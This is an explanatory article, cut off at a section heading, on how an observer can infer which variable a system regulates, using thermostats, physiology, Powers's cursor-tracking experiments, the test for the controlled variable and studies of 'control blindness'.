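# Inferring what a system is regulating from its external behaviour

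## What it means to regulate something, and why an onlooker cannot see it

A system regulates a quantity when it senses that quantity and acts to keep it near a preferred value. A thermostat regulates temperature, and the human body regulates blood pressure, blood glucose and the concentrations of several salts. Some psychologists think everyday behaviour, even lifting a cup of tea to the lips, works the same way. An onlooker can record what the system does and measure its surroundings. It is harder to determine which quantity the system senses and the value at which it holds it, and several guesses usually fit the same record. Physiologists and psychologists have faced this problem for decades, and people who study trained AI agents now face it too.

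### A thermostat and its loop

A thermostat that controls a heater has a sensor inside its casing, whose signal depends on the sensor's own temperature. The thermostat compares this signal with a reference value, the temperature set on the dial, and the difference is the error. The further the sensor's temperature falls below the dial setting, the more heat the heater gives. (Many household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, but a smoothly varying heater is easier to reason about.) The heat travels through the air of the room back to the sensor, along what engineers call the feedback path. The feedback is negative because the heat reduces the error that triggered it, and this keeps the sensor close to the dial setting. Influences on the sensor's temperature that do not come from the system's own actions, such as an open window or a room full of guests, are called disturbances.

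The body has the same parts. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists a sensor, a mechanism that sets the normal range, an error detector, a controller that turns the error into commands, and effectors (the organs that carry out the commands). For blood pressure, the sensors are stretch receptors in the large arteries, the control centre is in the brain stem, and the effectors are the heart and blood vessels.

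Cause and effect run in a circle here. The sensor's temperature changes the heater's output while the heater's output changes the sensor's temperature, so it makes little sense to call one the stimulus and the other the response. The Psychologist gives the example of a sugary meal: the meal disturbs blood glucose, the body then counteracts the disturbance, and treating the meal as a stimulus that triggers a glucose response ignores the feedback loop.

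William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, pointed out that a system of this kind hardly needs to act when nothing disturbs it, and that most of its output goes into opposing disturbances. Its actions therefore follow the disturbances closely, while the quantity it regulates barely moves. Over a winter, for example, a heater's output would follow the weather, although the thermostat has no sensor outdoors. An onlooker is least likely to look at the room temperature, which the thermostat regulates, because it stays nearly constant.

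Powers summed up the principle in the words ["control systems control what they sense"](). 

The phrase comes from Powers (1973), an article in *Science*, and it applies literally to the thermostat. The thermostat senses only the temperature of a small component in its own casing, but it affects many things, including the air by the window, the humidity, and the fuel bill. Those that the loop does not hold steady are side effects. The observer measures whatever the instruments happen to reach, which may be the sensed quantity, a side effect, or something in between.

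In an example from the same article, a rat presses a lever for food. Each press sends a current to the apparatus, so the current is easy to record and correlates perfectly with the pressing. But if the experimenter cuts the circuit and delivers the food some other way, the rat does nothing to restore the current. Marken makes a similar point about pilots in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. A pilot keeps the displayed values of pitch, roll and yaw where she wants them, and this determines the aircraft's actual attitude. If the display were off by two degrees, the aircraft would fly two degrees off even though the pilot controlled the displayed values perfectly.

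### A lamp beside the thermostat

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C. For weeks the room is also at 20 °C, because nothing makes the sensor warmer or colder than the air around it. Then somebody puts a reading lamp on the shelf below the thermostat. The lamp adds almost no heat to the room, but it keeps the sensor 3 °C warmer than the air. As the sensor warms towards 23 °C, the heater cuts back. The room and the sensor then cool until the sensor is back at 20 °C, which leaves the room at 17 °C.

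An observer with a thermometer in the middle of a room sees the temperature fall from a steady 20 °C to a steady 17 °C. Somebody may have turned the thermostat down, or the thermostat may still be holding its sensor, elsewhere, at 20 °C. Both explanations fit the record. Opening a window does not distinguish them, because it cools the sensor along with the middle of the room. In either case the heater works harder and the room returns to about 17 °C. To tell which is right, the observer needs a disturbance that changes the temperature at only one of the two places.

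| Disturbance | If the system regulates mid-room air at 17 °C | If the system regulates its sensor at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window, which cools room and sensor alike | Heater works harder; room returns to 17 °C | Heater works harder; room returns to 17 °C |
| Warm only the sensor by a further 1 °C | Heater output does not change; room stays at 17 °C | Heater cuts back; room falls to 16 °C |
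| Keep the sensor at its present temperature in a small box, and add enough heat to warm the room by 2 °C | Heater cuts back; room stays at 17 °C | Heater output does not change; room rises to 19 °C |

The thermostat behaves as in the last column. The heater lets the room drift away from the value it was supposedly maintaining when the observer warms only the sensor, and does not respond when the observer warms only the room. The thermostat therefore does not regulate mid-room temperature.

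These two tests do not determine the dial setting, however. A thermostat set to 17 °C, with no lamp near it, would also let the room fall by one degree in the first test and rise by two in the second. The observer can find the setting by holding a thermometer against the sensor, where the lamp warms both equally. It reads 20 °C, the same as before the lamp arrived. Switching the lamp off also shows that the setting is 20 °C, since the room then climbs back to that temperature with nobody touching the dial.

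### Three questions that people run together

The observer who said "Somebody lowered the setting" made a claim about the reference value, and mistakenly took for granted that the regulated variable was the temperature in the middle of the room. A more basic question is whether the system regulates anything at all.

A variable can hold steady without being regulated. A cup of coffee left on a table settles at room temperature and stays there, but nothing in the cup regulates its temperature. Movement towards an end point isn't sufficient evidence of regulation either. Marken recalls William James's 1890 comparison of iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both seem to head for a goal, but if a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings press against it and go no further, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet to reach her.

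For human body weight, this first question has long been open. According to *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (2011), the idea that the body regulates its fat came from observing that people eat about as much energy as they spend over long periods, and that fatness seems to resist disturbances to that balance. But Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, found no agreed account. In one model, a control system in the brain defends a set point, the physiologists' term for a reference value. In another, weight settles where the body's adaptations to over- or undereating leave it, with no need for feedback control. A third model has two set points with an undefended range between them. In their reading, studies of large populations give no consistent evidence for biological control of weight.

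Few doubt that the body regulates some variable related to its heat, but there is dispute over which one. Cheung's *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial* describes three leading models. In two of them, the body regulates temperature. In the third, it regulates its heat content, and a stable temperature is a by-product. In ordinary conditions temperature and heat content rise and fall together, as the room and the sensor did before the lamp.

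The reference value can also change, which creates a further difficulty. A patient with a fever and a marathon runner may have the same raised temperature, but the patient shivers under a blanket to get warmer or stay warm, while the runner sweats heavily. On the traditional account, the fever has raised the patient's set point, whereas the runner's set point is unchanged and exercise is producing heat faster than the body can shed it. An onlooker can distinguish the two cases by whether the body is working to warm or cool itself, but not by temperature alone. One point that confuses students, according to Modell and colleagues, is that a change in a regulated variable may come from either a disturbance or a shift in the set point.

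Sometimes one loop moves the reference value of another. Powers imagined a soldier pointing at a passing helicopter. If someone pushes the arm, it resists, so the soldier is regulating its position. But the arm still drifts over several seconds, because its position has to keep changing to stay pointed at the helicopter. An observer who saw only the drift might conclude that the soldier wasn't regulating the arm's position.

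### Two senses of "target"

A thermostat stores its target in a physical part, which one can find and adjust by opening the casing. In other systems, people use "target" for something weaker, a value that predicts what the system will do, whether or not any part of the mechanism represents it. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that in physiology, nobody knows in most cases which cells or molecules generate a set-point signal, and that physiologists can say only that certain systems behave as though there were one.

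Body temperature may be a case where no such signal exists. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (Imeri, 2017), a physiologist's account of having to rewrite his lectures, describes a model by the thermal physiologist Andrej Romanovsky. In this model, separate loops control shivering, sweating and the width of blood vessels in the skin, and each becomes active at its own threshold. Less demanding responses start before shivering. No part of the brain works out an overall body temperature and compares it with 37 °C. The steady temperature is a balance point, which Imeri likens to the position of a cane stuck loosely in the ground with ropes pulling it in different directions. A 2026 review, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, similarly argues that each threshold can count as a set point for its own effector, but that the term is misleading if it suggests a single fixed target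 for the body.

How little a steady value reveals about its source becomes plain in a simple model of body weight that Wirtshafter and Davis published in 1977. As SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* presents it, weight *W* changes over time *t* as

*W*(*t*) = (*s*/*h*)(1 − e^(−*ght*)),

where *s* is the strength of a sensory stimulus such as the taste of food, *h* is the strength of the feedback from body weight, and *g* affects how fast the weight changes. As time passes the exponential term shrinks to nothing and weight settles at *s*/*h*. Doubling *s* doubles the final weight, and doubling *h* halves it. The model contains no stored target weight.

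The formula solves an equation in which weight starts at zero and changes at the rate *g*(*s* − *hW*). This rate equals *gh*(*s*/*h* − *W*), so weight would change in the same way in a loop that compared it with a stored target of *s*/*h* and made corrections proportional to the difference. Nobody could tell the two apart from a chart of weight alone, but changing the food could distinguish them. In the Wirtshafter and Davis model, a tastier diet moves the settling point, while a loop with a stored target would counteract the extra eating as a disturbance.

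Both senses of the word were present when the modern discussion began. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to study machines and organisms through the relation of output to input, leaving internal structure aside. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that the definition was vague. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted the path of enemy aircraft. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, regards it as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

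To sharpen the definition, they turned to negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course using signals from the target. A machine that somebody has aimed at a light may also hit it, even though the machine is insensitive to light. From outside, a single successful run could look the same in both cases. The difference is whether signals from the goal guide the movement, and an observer who only watches successful runs cannot see that.

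Powers went further and placed the goal inside the system, as a reference signal that the system compares with what it senses. This made purpose a claim about mechanism. In a published reply to Powers, the psychologist Hayne Reese objected that key terms such as "reference signal" lacked adequate definitions based on observation. The objection is partly justified. If the only evidence for the signal is that behaviour keeps returning to a value, the signal adds nothing to the description until someone finds it in the mechanism or shows that it predicts what happens under a new disturbance. Researchers studying formal agents later made the weaker sense precise by asking how many different goals would predict the same behaviour.

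### "Controlled" and "regulated"

Powers and the psychologists who follow him use "controlled variable" to mean the quantity that a system defends. Modell and colleagues use the same words for nearly the opposite. They call blood pressure a regulated variable, because the body has sensors for it and keeps it within limits. They call heart rate a "nonregulated (controlled)" variable, because the body changes it to hold blood pressure steady and no sensor in that system measures it directly. A psychologist in Powers's tradition who read that heart rate is controlled would think that the body defends it.

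Physiologists do not all follow this usage either. In a passage Imeri quotes, Romanovsky calls body temperature the "common controlled variable" of the separate loops, using the term as psychologists do. "Regulated variable" is the safer term for the quantity that a system senses and acts to keep near a reference value. An observed variable is a quantity that an outsider measures, and a candidate variable is one that somebody proposes as the regulated variable and tests.

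Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, listed four blunders that had held psychology back, one of which was failing to describe control from the behaving system's point of view. His remedy was a test in which the experimenter disturbs a candidate variable and checks whether the system cancels the effect. The test is easiest to follow when the experimenter has told a person what to hold steady, so the cases start with someone keeping a cursor in place on a screen. Breathing and catching fly balls come next. Nobody chose the target in these cases, but experiments can still distinguish between the candidates. The later cases are simulated agents, a game-playing network and language models. Training shaped their behaviour, and whether they have a target in the stronger sense is often disputed.

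## A person holding a cursor steady: the basic test

In the 1978 article that listed psychology's four blunders, Powers also reported six experiments with practised volunteers. Each volunteer held a control stick pivoted near the elbow and watched a cursor, a short bar of light that could move only up and down over a grid of dots on a cathode-ray screen. Sixty times a second, the computer added the stick's position to a second number, the disturbance, and drew the cursor at the sum. The disturbance varied randomly but slowly, with no swings much faster than one cycle in five seconds, and the volunteer could detect it only through its effect on the cursor.

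Powers began each run with the disturbance at zero and noted where the volunteer kept the cursor. He then switched the disturbance on, typically for a minute. He took the first reading even when he had told the volunteer where to hold the cursor, because people did not always keep it where he meant. He had originally used regular sine waves as disturbances, but switched to random numbers after a critic suggested that the volunteers were memorising the waves. The random numbers would repeat only after 37,000 hours.

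In Experiment 1 the volunteer kept the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale while the stick moved widely, and a plot of the stick's position was close to a mirror image of the disturbance. In Experiment 2 the volunteer picked another height and held the cursor there just as well. The apparatus was the same, so the new reference value must have come from the volunteer.

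In Experiment 3, the volunteer moved the cursor in a slow rhythm of their choosing instead of holding it in a fixed position. With the disturbance off, the stick moved in the same rhythm as the cursor, and an onlooker would have thought the volunteer was simply making a rhythmic arm movement. With the disturbance on, the cursor kept its rhythm but the stick's movements became irregular. Powers judged this result by eye, which he thought adequate for a demonstration but not for serious work.

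### Two equations and the loop gain

Powers described the arrangement with two equations:

*o* = *f*(*i*)

*i* = *g*(*o*) + *h*(*d*)

Here *i* is the input (the cursor position the volunteer sees), *o* is the output (the position of the stick) and *d* is the disturbance. The function *f* describes the volunteer, *g* the feedback path from stick to cursor, and *h* the path from disturbance to cursor. In the first three experiments the second equation is *i* = *o* + *d*.

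Neither equation assumes that the volunteer is regulating anything. What happens depends on how strongly the two halves of the loop act on each other. Let *i*₀ and *o*₀ be the values of input and output when the disturbance has no effect. Let *U* be the change in output for each unit of change in input, and *V* the change in input for each unit of change in output. Then

*o* − *o*₀ = *U*(*i* − *i*₀)

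*i* − *i*₀ = *V*(*o* − *o*₀) + *h*(*d*)

Both hold at once. Substituting the first into the second and collecting terms gives

*i* − *i*₀ = *h*(*d*) / (1 − *UV*)

The product *UV* is the loop gain, the factor by which a small change in the input is multiplied in one trip round the loop. If it is negative, the output opposes whatever moved the input. Powers fitted a simulation to the data and estimated a loop gain of −30 or more negative for most volunteers.

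Suppose the disturbance alone would push the cursor up by 10 units. With a loop gain of −30 the divisor is 31, so the cursor ends up 10/31, or about 0.3 units, from where it started. The stick cancels the other 9.7 units. As the gain gets stronger, the cursor's error shrinks towards zero and the stick's effect approaches the exact opposite of the disturbance. This is why the cursor's trace in Experiment 1 was nearly flat and the stick's was a mirror image of the disturbance.

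Without feedback the loop gain is zero and the cursor moves the full 10 units. This is the classical picture, in which a stimulus causes a response and nothing further happens. With positive feedback the cursor moves farther. A gain of 0.5 turns the 10 units into 20, a gain of 0.9 turns them into 100, and at a gain of 1 or above the loop never settles. Powers therefore expected natural systems with useful amounts of positive feedback to be rare.

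Real limbs take time to move, so Powers let the output go only a fraction of the way towards its computed value at each step. With a gain of −30, an error of 10 gives a computed value of −300. If the fraction is 1/31, the first step moves the stick by −300/31, or about −9.7 units, which leaves the cursor about 0.3 units from its starting place. With any fraction below 2/31, the calculation converges to the same answer as the equations. If the person instead responded in full to each error before seeing the result, the error would grow from 10 to −290 and then to 8,710, so the loop can't be treated as a series of such turns.

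### The behavioural illusion

When the loop gain is strongly negative, the input hardly leaves *i*₀, and the second of Powers's equations becomes *g*(*o*) = *i*₀ − *h*(*d*). Solving it for the output gives

*o* = *g*⁻¹(*i*₀ − *h*(*d*))

where *g*⁻¹ is the inverse of the feedback path, the function that undoes *g*. The function *f*, which described the volunteer, has dropped out. An experimenter who varies the disturbance, records the action and plots one against the other will get a clean curve and may take it for a law of the organism's behaviour. But its shape comes from the environment. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

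Powers demonstrated this in Experiment 4, which repeated Experiment 1 but changed the link between stick and cursor to *g*(*x*) = *Ax* + *Bx*³. Per unit of displacement from the centre, the stick now had a third as much effect on the cursor near the centre as at the edges. *A* = 1 and *B* = 2 give this proportion if the stick runs from −1 to 1. With these values, the stick must move to −0.5 to cancel a disturbance of 0.75, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. It must move to −1 to cancel a disturbance of 3, so four times the disturbance requires only twice the movement. A researcher who did not know about the altered stick could easily report that people become less responsive as a stimulus grows stronger.

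The volunteers' data followed the predicted curve, and the cursor still strayed by only about 2 per cent. Most volunteers did not notice the change. Powers then chose values of *A* and *B* that reversed the stick's effect near the centre of the screen, making the feedback there positive. Most people noticed this, and a few complained that the handle was broken or the computer was malfunctioning. The volunteers jumped across the reversed region to the nearest place where the feedback was negative again, and everywhere else they followed the inverse of the new feedback path.

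Powers gave an example from outside the laboratory. A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns to follow a passing bug, and the turn matches the bug's movement very precisely. On Powers's account, the bird turns to keep the bug's image in one place on its retina. The geometry of vision then produces the precise match, even if the bird's nerves and muscles respond quite unevenly. In the stimulus-response account, the image's movement across the retina triggers a finely calibrated turn, but if the bird tracks well, the image hardly moves, so there is very little movement to trigger the turn.

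Powers applied the same reasoning to an animal that must press a lever *n* times for each pellet of food. If the animal regulates the rate at which food arrives, with a target of two pellets a minute, it has to press 20 times a minute when *n* is 10 and 40 times when *n* is 20. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the pressing should halve, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers noted that animals do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and press less when they get free food. He also conceded that the effort required by extreme schedules would be another disturbance.

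The equations give a rough idea of how far the illusion extends. At a loop gain of −30, making the person twice as responsive changes the stick's contribution from 9.7 units to 9.8, a difference that few experiments would detect. At a loop gain of −1, the same change takes it from 5 units to 6.7, and the person's properties begin to show. Marken states that in conventional experiments, the relation between cause and behaviour reflects the organism only if the causal path runs one way. Powers believed that natural conditions never satisfy this requirement, and wrote that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down. That claim is too sweeping, because if a light flashes and goes out before anyone could press a button, the press cannot alter the flash. Researchers still need to establish for each experiment whether some other loop distorts the results.

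### Four cursors and one stick

In the first four experiments, Powers knew what the volunteer was regulating because only one thing on the screen could move. Experiment 5 showed four cursors side by side, each disturbed independently. One stick always moved all four by equal amounts, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The volunteer could see all four cursors, but picked one and held it steady while the other three wandered.

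To find the regulated cursor, Powers compared how much each one varied with how much it should have varied. If the stick and a disturbance moved independently of each other, the variance of their sum (variance being the usual statistical measure of spread) would equal the sum of their variances. This is the expected variance, *V*exp. The observed variance, *V*obs, is much smaller if the stick has been cancelling the disturbance. The stability factor, which is legible in the 1989 reprint of Powers, is

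*S* = 1 − √(*V*exp / *V*obs)

A value of zero means that the person's actions neither steady nor unsettle the variable, and a negative value means that they steady it. For the regulated cursor, *S* typically lay between −4 and −9, which means that the cursor's standard deviation was between a fifth and a tenth of what chance would give. For the other cursors, *S* ranged from −1 to +1 on short runs and was close to zero on ten-minute runs.

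Some tracking demonstrations use other scales. *Nature of Control*, an online one, reports the ratio of expected to observed variation. Others use 1 − *V*obs/*V*exp, which approaches 1 when control is good. On this second scale, Powers's −4 and −9 become 0.96 and 0.99.

Powers then checked that the volunteer had to see the cursor to regulate it. When he covered the regulated cursor with a strip of card, it began to wander like the rest. Covering any or all of the others made no difference.

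In Experiment 6, Powers asked volunteers to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Most did not understand at first, and some needed broad hints. Eventually they saw that they could keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other, or one a fixed distance above the other, while both drifted up and down the screen. They could also keep three cursors in a straight line, or at a fixed angle with one of them at the corner. Powers counted 16 variables that a person could hold constant, including the four single positions. Because the stick moves in only one dimension, a person can regulate only one of these at a time. Some other variables cannot be regulated at all. For instance, the stick moves the first and third cursors equally, so it cannot change the gap between them.

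An observer who considered only single cursors would struggle to interpret Experiment 6. Suppose the volunteer keeps the first and fourth cursors level and all the disturbances are equally strong. The stick then moves each cursor by half the difference between their disturbances, so both cursors follow the average of the two. Each cursor's variance is 0.5 times that of a single disturbance, compared with an expected 1.5 times, so *S* is 1 − √3, or about −0.7. This is within the range Powers found for unregulated cursors on short runs. The observer might conclude that the volunteer was regulating nothing, or regulating two things poorly, even though the volunteer was keeping the distance between the cursors nearly constant.

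Covering the cursors one at a time also helps show what the volunteer is regulating. If it is the position of a single cursor, covering that cursor disrupts control and covering any of the other three does not. Two of the four cursors have this effect if the volunteer is keeping a pair level, and three do if the variable is a straight line or an angle. The test cannot distinguish the line from the angle when both depend on the same three cursors, so the observer has to calculate each variable from the recording and see which one stays steadier.

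### Causes that leave no correlation

Across the multi-cursor experiments, the correlation between the regulated cursor and the stick was normally below .1, and often zero to two decimal places. The correlation between the disturbance and the stick was normally above .99, though the volunteer could not see the disturbance. Unregulated cursors had correlations with the stick from 0 to .8. A researcher using ordinary statistics to find the cause of the stick's movements would therefore have ruled out the regulated cursor.

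Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, described a three-cursor version for home computers and asked readers to imagine a visible marker showing the size of the disturbance. The person at the stick could ignore the marker and perform as well as before. But a bystander would see the marker and the stick make large, smooth, matching movements while the cursor barely moved, and would naturally conclude that the person was responding to the marker.

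The correlation is missing because of how the output builds up over time. Powers's data suggested that the stick's position followed the accumulated error, so the error at any moment determined how fast the stick was moving rather than where it was. The steady-state equations do not fully explain the missing correlation because they make the output *U* times the error, and two quantities in fixed proportion correlate perfectly, however small one of them is.

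Kennaway (2013) proved in *When causation does not imply correlation* that, under mild conditions, a quantity that stays within bounds has zero correlation, in the long run, with its own rate of change. Intuitively, this is because it passes through each value about as often on the way up as on the way down. He also simulated a controller of this kind for 1,000 seconds, with the reference value fixed at zero and a slowly varying random disturbance. The regulated variable's spread was about one twenty-third of the disturbance's.

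| Pair of variables | Direct causal link in the simulation? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated variable and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and regulated variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the regulated variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway estimates that correlations smaller than about 0.05 in these runs are indistinguishable from zero. The strong correlations are thus exactly those between variables with no direct link.

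This matters for a family of statistical methods that infer causes from observational data. They represent possible causes as diagrams of arrows between variables and keep only the diagrams that fit the observed correlations. Most of these methods assume Faithfulness, which is roughly the idea that causation always produces a correlation. A control system works by cancelling the effect of disturbances on the regulated variable. This cancellation persists when the parameters change or the researcher collects more data, so it isn't the rare coincidence that the usual defence of Faithfulness takes exact cancellation to be. Applied to the figures in the table, such a method would link the disturbance to the output and leave the regulated variable with no arrows.

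Faster measurement sometimes helps. In another of Kennaway's examples, a randomly varying voltage drives a current through a capacitor, and the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. A researcher who samples both at long intervals gets a shapeless cloud of points, from which no statistic can recover the relation, whereas rapid sampling shows smooth paths. Experiments can also reveal the true links, but when somebody pushes on a variable and it doesn't move as it should, the observer has to read the missing effect as evidence that another system is acting on it.

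### The test step by step

Powers turned this reasoning into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable, which he jokingly described as the closest thing he knew to mind reading. His 1979 version has nine steps.

1. Choose a candidate variable and define it well enough to measure. "The car" will not do, but its speed or its direction will.
2. Disturb the candidate by various amounts and in various directions. One push might happen to coincide with something that the system was about to do anyway.
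3. Predict how far each disturbance would move the candidate if no control system were acting. The rest of the test depends on getting this right.
4. Measure how far the candidate actually moves.
5. If it moves about as far as predicted, stop. The observer has found no control of this variable under these conditions. The system may still be regulating something else in the same scene, or may regulate this variable on another occasion.
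6. If it moves much less than predicted, find what is opposing the disturbance and check that the opposition varies systematically with it. A positive result establishes resistance. It does not establish that the resistance is active, or that the candidate is the thing being defended.
7. Look for a means by which the system could sense the candidate. If there seems to be none, stop, because regulation remains unproven. The observer may also have overlooked the sensor.
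8. Block the sensor. If the disturbance now has its full effect, the system needs that sensor to resist it. If the resistance continues, the observer has blocked the wrong one.
9. If the candidate has passed every step, conclude that it is the regulated variable and that the value at which it stays is its reference value.

Powers illustrated the procedure with a life-sized statue that stays upright when someone pushes it. There may be an iron rod behind it, in which case the prediction in step 3 was wrong and no control system is needed. But suppose the base tilts against every push by just the right amount. The observer follows the wires from the motors in the base to a black box and, thinking of tilt as something visible, looks for a photocell and finds one nearby. Covering it turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists pushes. The observer then finds strain gauges in the base,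 which register where the statue's weight bears down. When the observer disconnects the gauges, the statue tilts.

The statue's tilt had passed the first six steps of the test, but the system was sensing the position of the load. Tilt and load position normally change together, as the temperatures at the thermostat's sensor and in the middle of the room did before the lamp was there.

The conclusion in step 9 is slightly stronger than the earlier steps justify. The straight line and the angle in Experiment 6 could both pass the covering check, and both might pass step 5 if its standard of stability is loose enough. A positive result is much stronger when the observer has tested rival candidates on the same recording and chosen disturbances that make their values diverge. Experiments with a knotted rubber band and with dots on a screen show that rivals are easy to overlook.

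### Weak pushes, strong pushes and springs

The test can fail if the disturbance is too small, too strong or too fast. In Experiment 1 the cursor strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale even under good control, so a disturbance worth 1 per cent would be hidden by that variation. A person may also see a small deviation and not bother to correct it. If a disturbance pushes the cursor by 10 units and the stick can offset only 6, the cursor moves by at least 4, and the observer may wrongly report that nobody was regulating it. The observer may make the same mistake when the disturbance is too fast, because the person's correction arrives late.

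The remedy is to use disturbances of various sizes and to begin slowly. Marken recommends smooth, slow disturbances in *Detection of Intention*, an online demonstration in which several cars trail a red one around the screen. When the user nudges the red car with the mouse, only the car following it on purpose is affected, because the others just happen to be travelling the same way. Even so, a negative result applies only to the sizes and speeds the observer tried. A large disturbance can also bring in a second control system. In Powers's story, a groundskeeper arrests the experimenter once the statue tilts noticeably.

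Passive objects resist disturbances too. A nail holds a plank in place and a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but Kennaway counts neither as a control system, because neither draws on a source of energy to maintain a set value. He also notes that the data can distinguish the ball from a controller that accumulates error. Under a steady push, the ball comes to rest a little way up the side, at a distance proportional to the push, while the controller keeps correcting until the variable is back at its reference value.

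This difference does not distinguish every passive system from a controller. A controller whose output is simply proportional to its error leaves a small permanent deviation, just as a spring does. With a loop gain of −30, that deviation is 1/31 of the disturbance's effect, and a spring of the right stiffness would leave the same deviation. An observer with only the record of pushes and movements could not tell the two apart. Powers's later steps can, because blocking the controller's sensor abolishes its resistance, while a spring has no sensor.

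### A disputed illusion: speed and curvature

When people draw curves, they slow down in the tight bends. The speed of the hand is often roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of the bend, a relationship called a power law. Many researchers have taken this law as a clue to how the nervous system plans or produces movement. In *The power law of movement*, Marken and Shaffer (2017) argued that the law is a statistical artefact and an example of the behavioural illusion.

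Their argument starts from the formulas. Let *v* be the speed and *r* the radius of curvature, and let *D* be the size of the cross product of the hand's velocity and acceleration, which measures how strongly the hand is accelerating sideways, multiplied by its speed. By definition *r* = *v*³/*D*, and therefore

*v* = *D*^(1/3) × *r*^(1/3)

for any smooth curved movement whatever. A researcher who fits speed to radius and leaves out *D* will get an exponent of one third, shifted up or down according to how *D* happens to vary with *r*. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law comes from the way in which researchers calculate the two quantities.

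Zago and colleagues (2018), in *The speed-curvature power law of movements*, rejected this. They reported that the exponent changes with the shape that people draw and with the surroundings, added data from fruit-fly larvae, and gave mathematical and physical examples of movements that break the law. A car going round a winding track at constant speed illustrates their point. Its speed does not depend on the radius of the bends, so the exponent is zero, yet the formula above still holds because *D* rises in the tight bends to compensate. The formula is true of every movement, so it cannot explain why hands follow the power law and the car does not.

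Zago and colleagues have the stronger case on the algebra. The regularity is a fact about particular movements, though this alone does not settle whether the nervous system aims at it or produces it as a side effect. Experiment 4 is unaffected either way, because Powers changed the feedback path himself and the measured curve changed to match. Marken and Shaffer's case rests instead on a formula that connects two measurements of a single movement.

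### Choosing the disturbances in advance

Powers chose his disturbances by judgement. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes a way to check beforehand whether a set of disturbances could separate the candidates. The framework borrows from system identification, the branch of engineering that reconstructs an unknown system from its responses to chosen inputs. The paper gives examples of how one might apply the framework in virtual reality but reports no experiments.

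The central quantity is the discriminatory power of a set of disturbances. For each pair of rival models, the experimenter finds the disturbance in the set that makes their predictions differ most and calculates that difference. The discriminatory power is the smallest of these differences. If it is zero, there may be two models that no disturbance in the set can tell apart, and repeating the experiment will not help.

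If Powers had given the first and third cursors the same disturbance in Experiment 5, they would have moved together throughout, because the stick moves both in the same direction. No one could then have told from a recording, however long, which cursor the volunteer was holding steady. Independent disturbances separate the cursors, as does a strip of card, which counts as another kind of perturbation. Taken literally, the definition suits a short list of distinct candidates like this one. If the models differ in a continuous quantity, such as loop gain, two of them can be arbitrarily similar, so the smallest difference falls to zero however good the experiment is.

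Cipresso also asks for a stricter check of the finished model. The researcher fits the model to the person's responses to some disturbances, then tests it on new ones, and accepts it only if its behaviour stays within a stated distance of the person's on all of them. The result applies only to the range of disturbances, outputs and durations set at the start. If a model of Powers's volunteers passed a test that used only slow disturbances, the researcher could conclude nothing from it about fast ones.

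This check compares behaviour, so two models with different regulated variables can both pass if they behave alike throughout the chosen range. Powers's requirement for a sensor helps here, because the models may predict different results when the observer hides something from the person.

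## What onlookers get wrong: a rubber band, and the angle between two dots

Somebody has to think of a candidate variable before the test for the controlled variable can begin. Powers counted 16 candidates in his four-cursor display, and an observer could easily overlook the right one. In later experiments, onlookers usually missed the regulated variable even in a simple task where they could see everything that mattered. Researchers may make the same mistake about a task as simple as keeping one dot level with another.

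### A knot, a dot and two pens

In 1973 Powers described a demonstration that needs a whiteboard, two pens and a rubber band knotted in the middle to form a figure of eight. Two people each put a pen through one loop and draw on the board. The demonstrator, on the right, moves his pen about. The volunteer, on the left, has a private instruction to keep the knot over a small dot in the middle of the board. Whenever the demonstrator pulls the knot one way, the volunteer has to move the other way to bring it back, so the volunteer's line is a copy of the demonstrator's, rotated 180 degrees.

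The regulated variable is the position of the knot relative to the dot, and the demonstrator's pen disturbs it. The volunteer's line is a side effect, but onlookers notice it far more than the knot, which hardly moves.

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed viewers a 32-second film of the demonstration and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. People are quick to see purposes in movement, and in a classic study by Heider and Simmel they did so even with animated geometric shapes. Measuring whether they see the right purposes is harder. Earlier studies had mostly used computer animations or people acting out an intention, often with a limited choice of answers. Here the volunteer had a real task that the researchers knew, and viewers could answer in their own words.

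In the first study, none of 102 visitors to university open days gave the right answer. The researchers then suggested to the viewers that the volunteer might be keeping the knot over the dot, played the film again and asked how likely this was. Most found it convincing. (The paper puts the number who rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 at both 75 per cent and 87 people, which do not agree, but either is a large majority.)

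The second study was online, and its description mentioned the knot because a few people in the first study had not noticed it. Of 203 respondents who were new to the demonstration, 26 (13 per cent) answered correctly. In the full sample of 236, people who had seen it before were far more likely to get it right, and men and younger people did somewhat better. Profession made no detectable difference, although the sample included 34 mental health professionals.

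In the third study, Willett and colleagues told 40 people to watch the knot as closely as possible and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five people in the first group and four in the second gave the right answer. The researchers concluded that inattention was unlikely to explain the failure, which they called "control blindness".

That conclusion needs some caution because the knot group's attention was divided. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the time they spent watching the knot at 4.8 and the time watching the pen at 4.3. The groups were also so small that the study would usually miss the effect even if watching the knot doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. Four people in the pen group succeeded and nobody in the first study did, although the set-up was otherwise the same. Chance would rarely produce that difference. The success rate probably depends on the audience or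 on how the researchers marked the answers, but it was low in all three studies.

### Kangaroos, maps and mirrors

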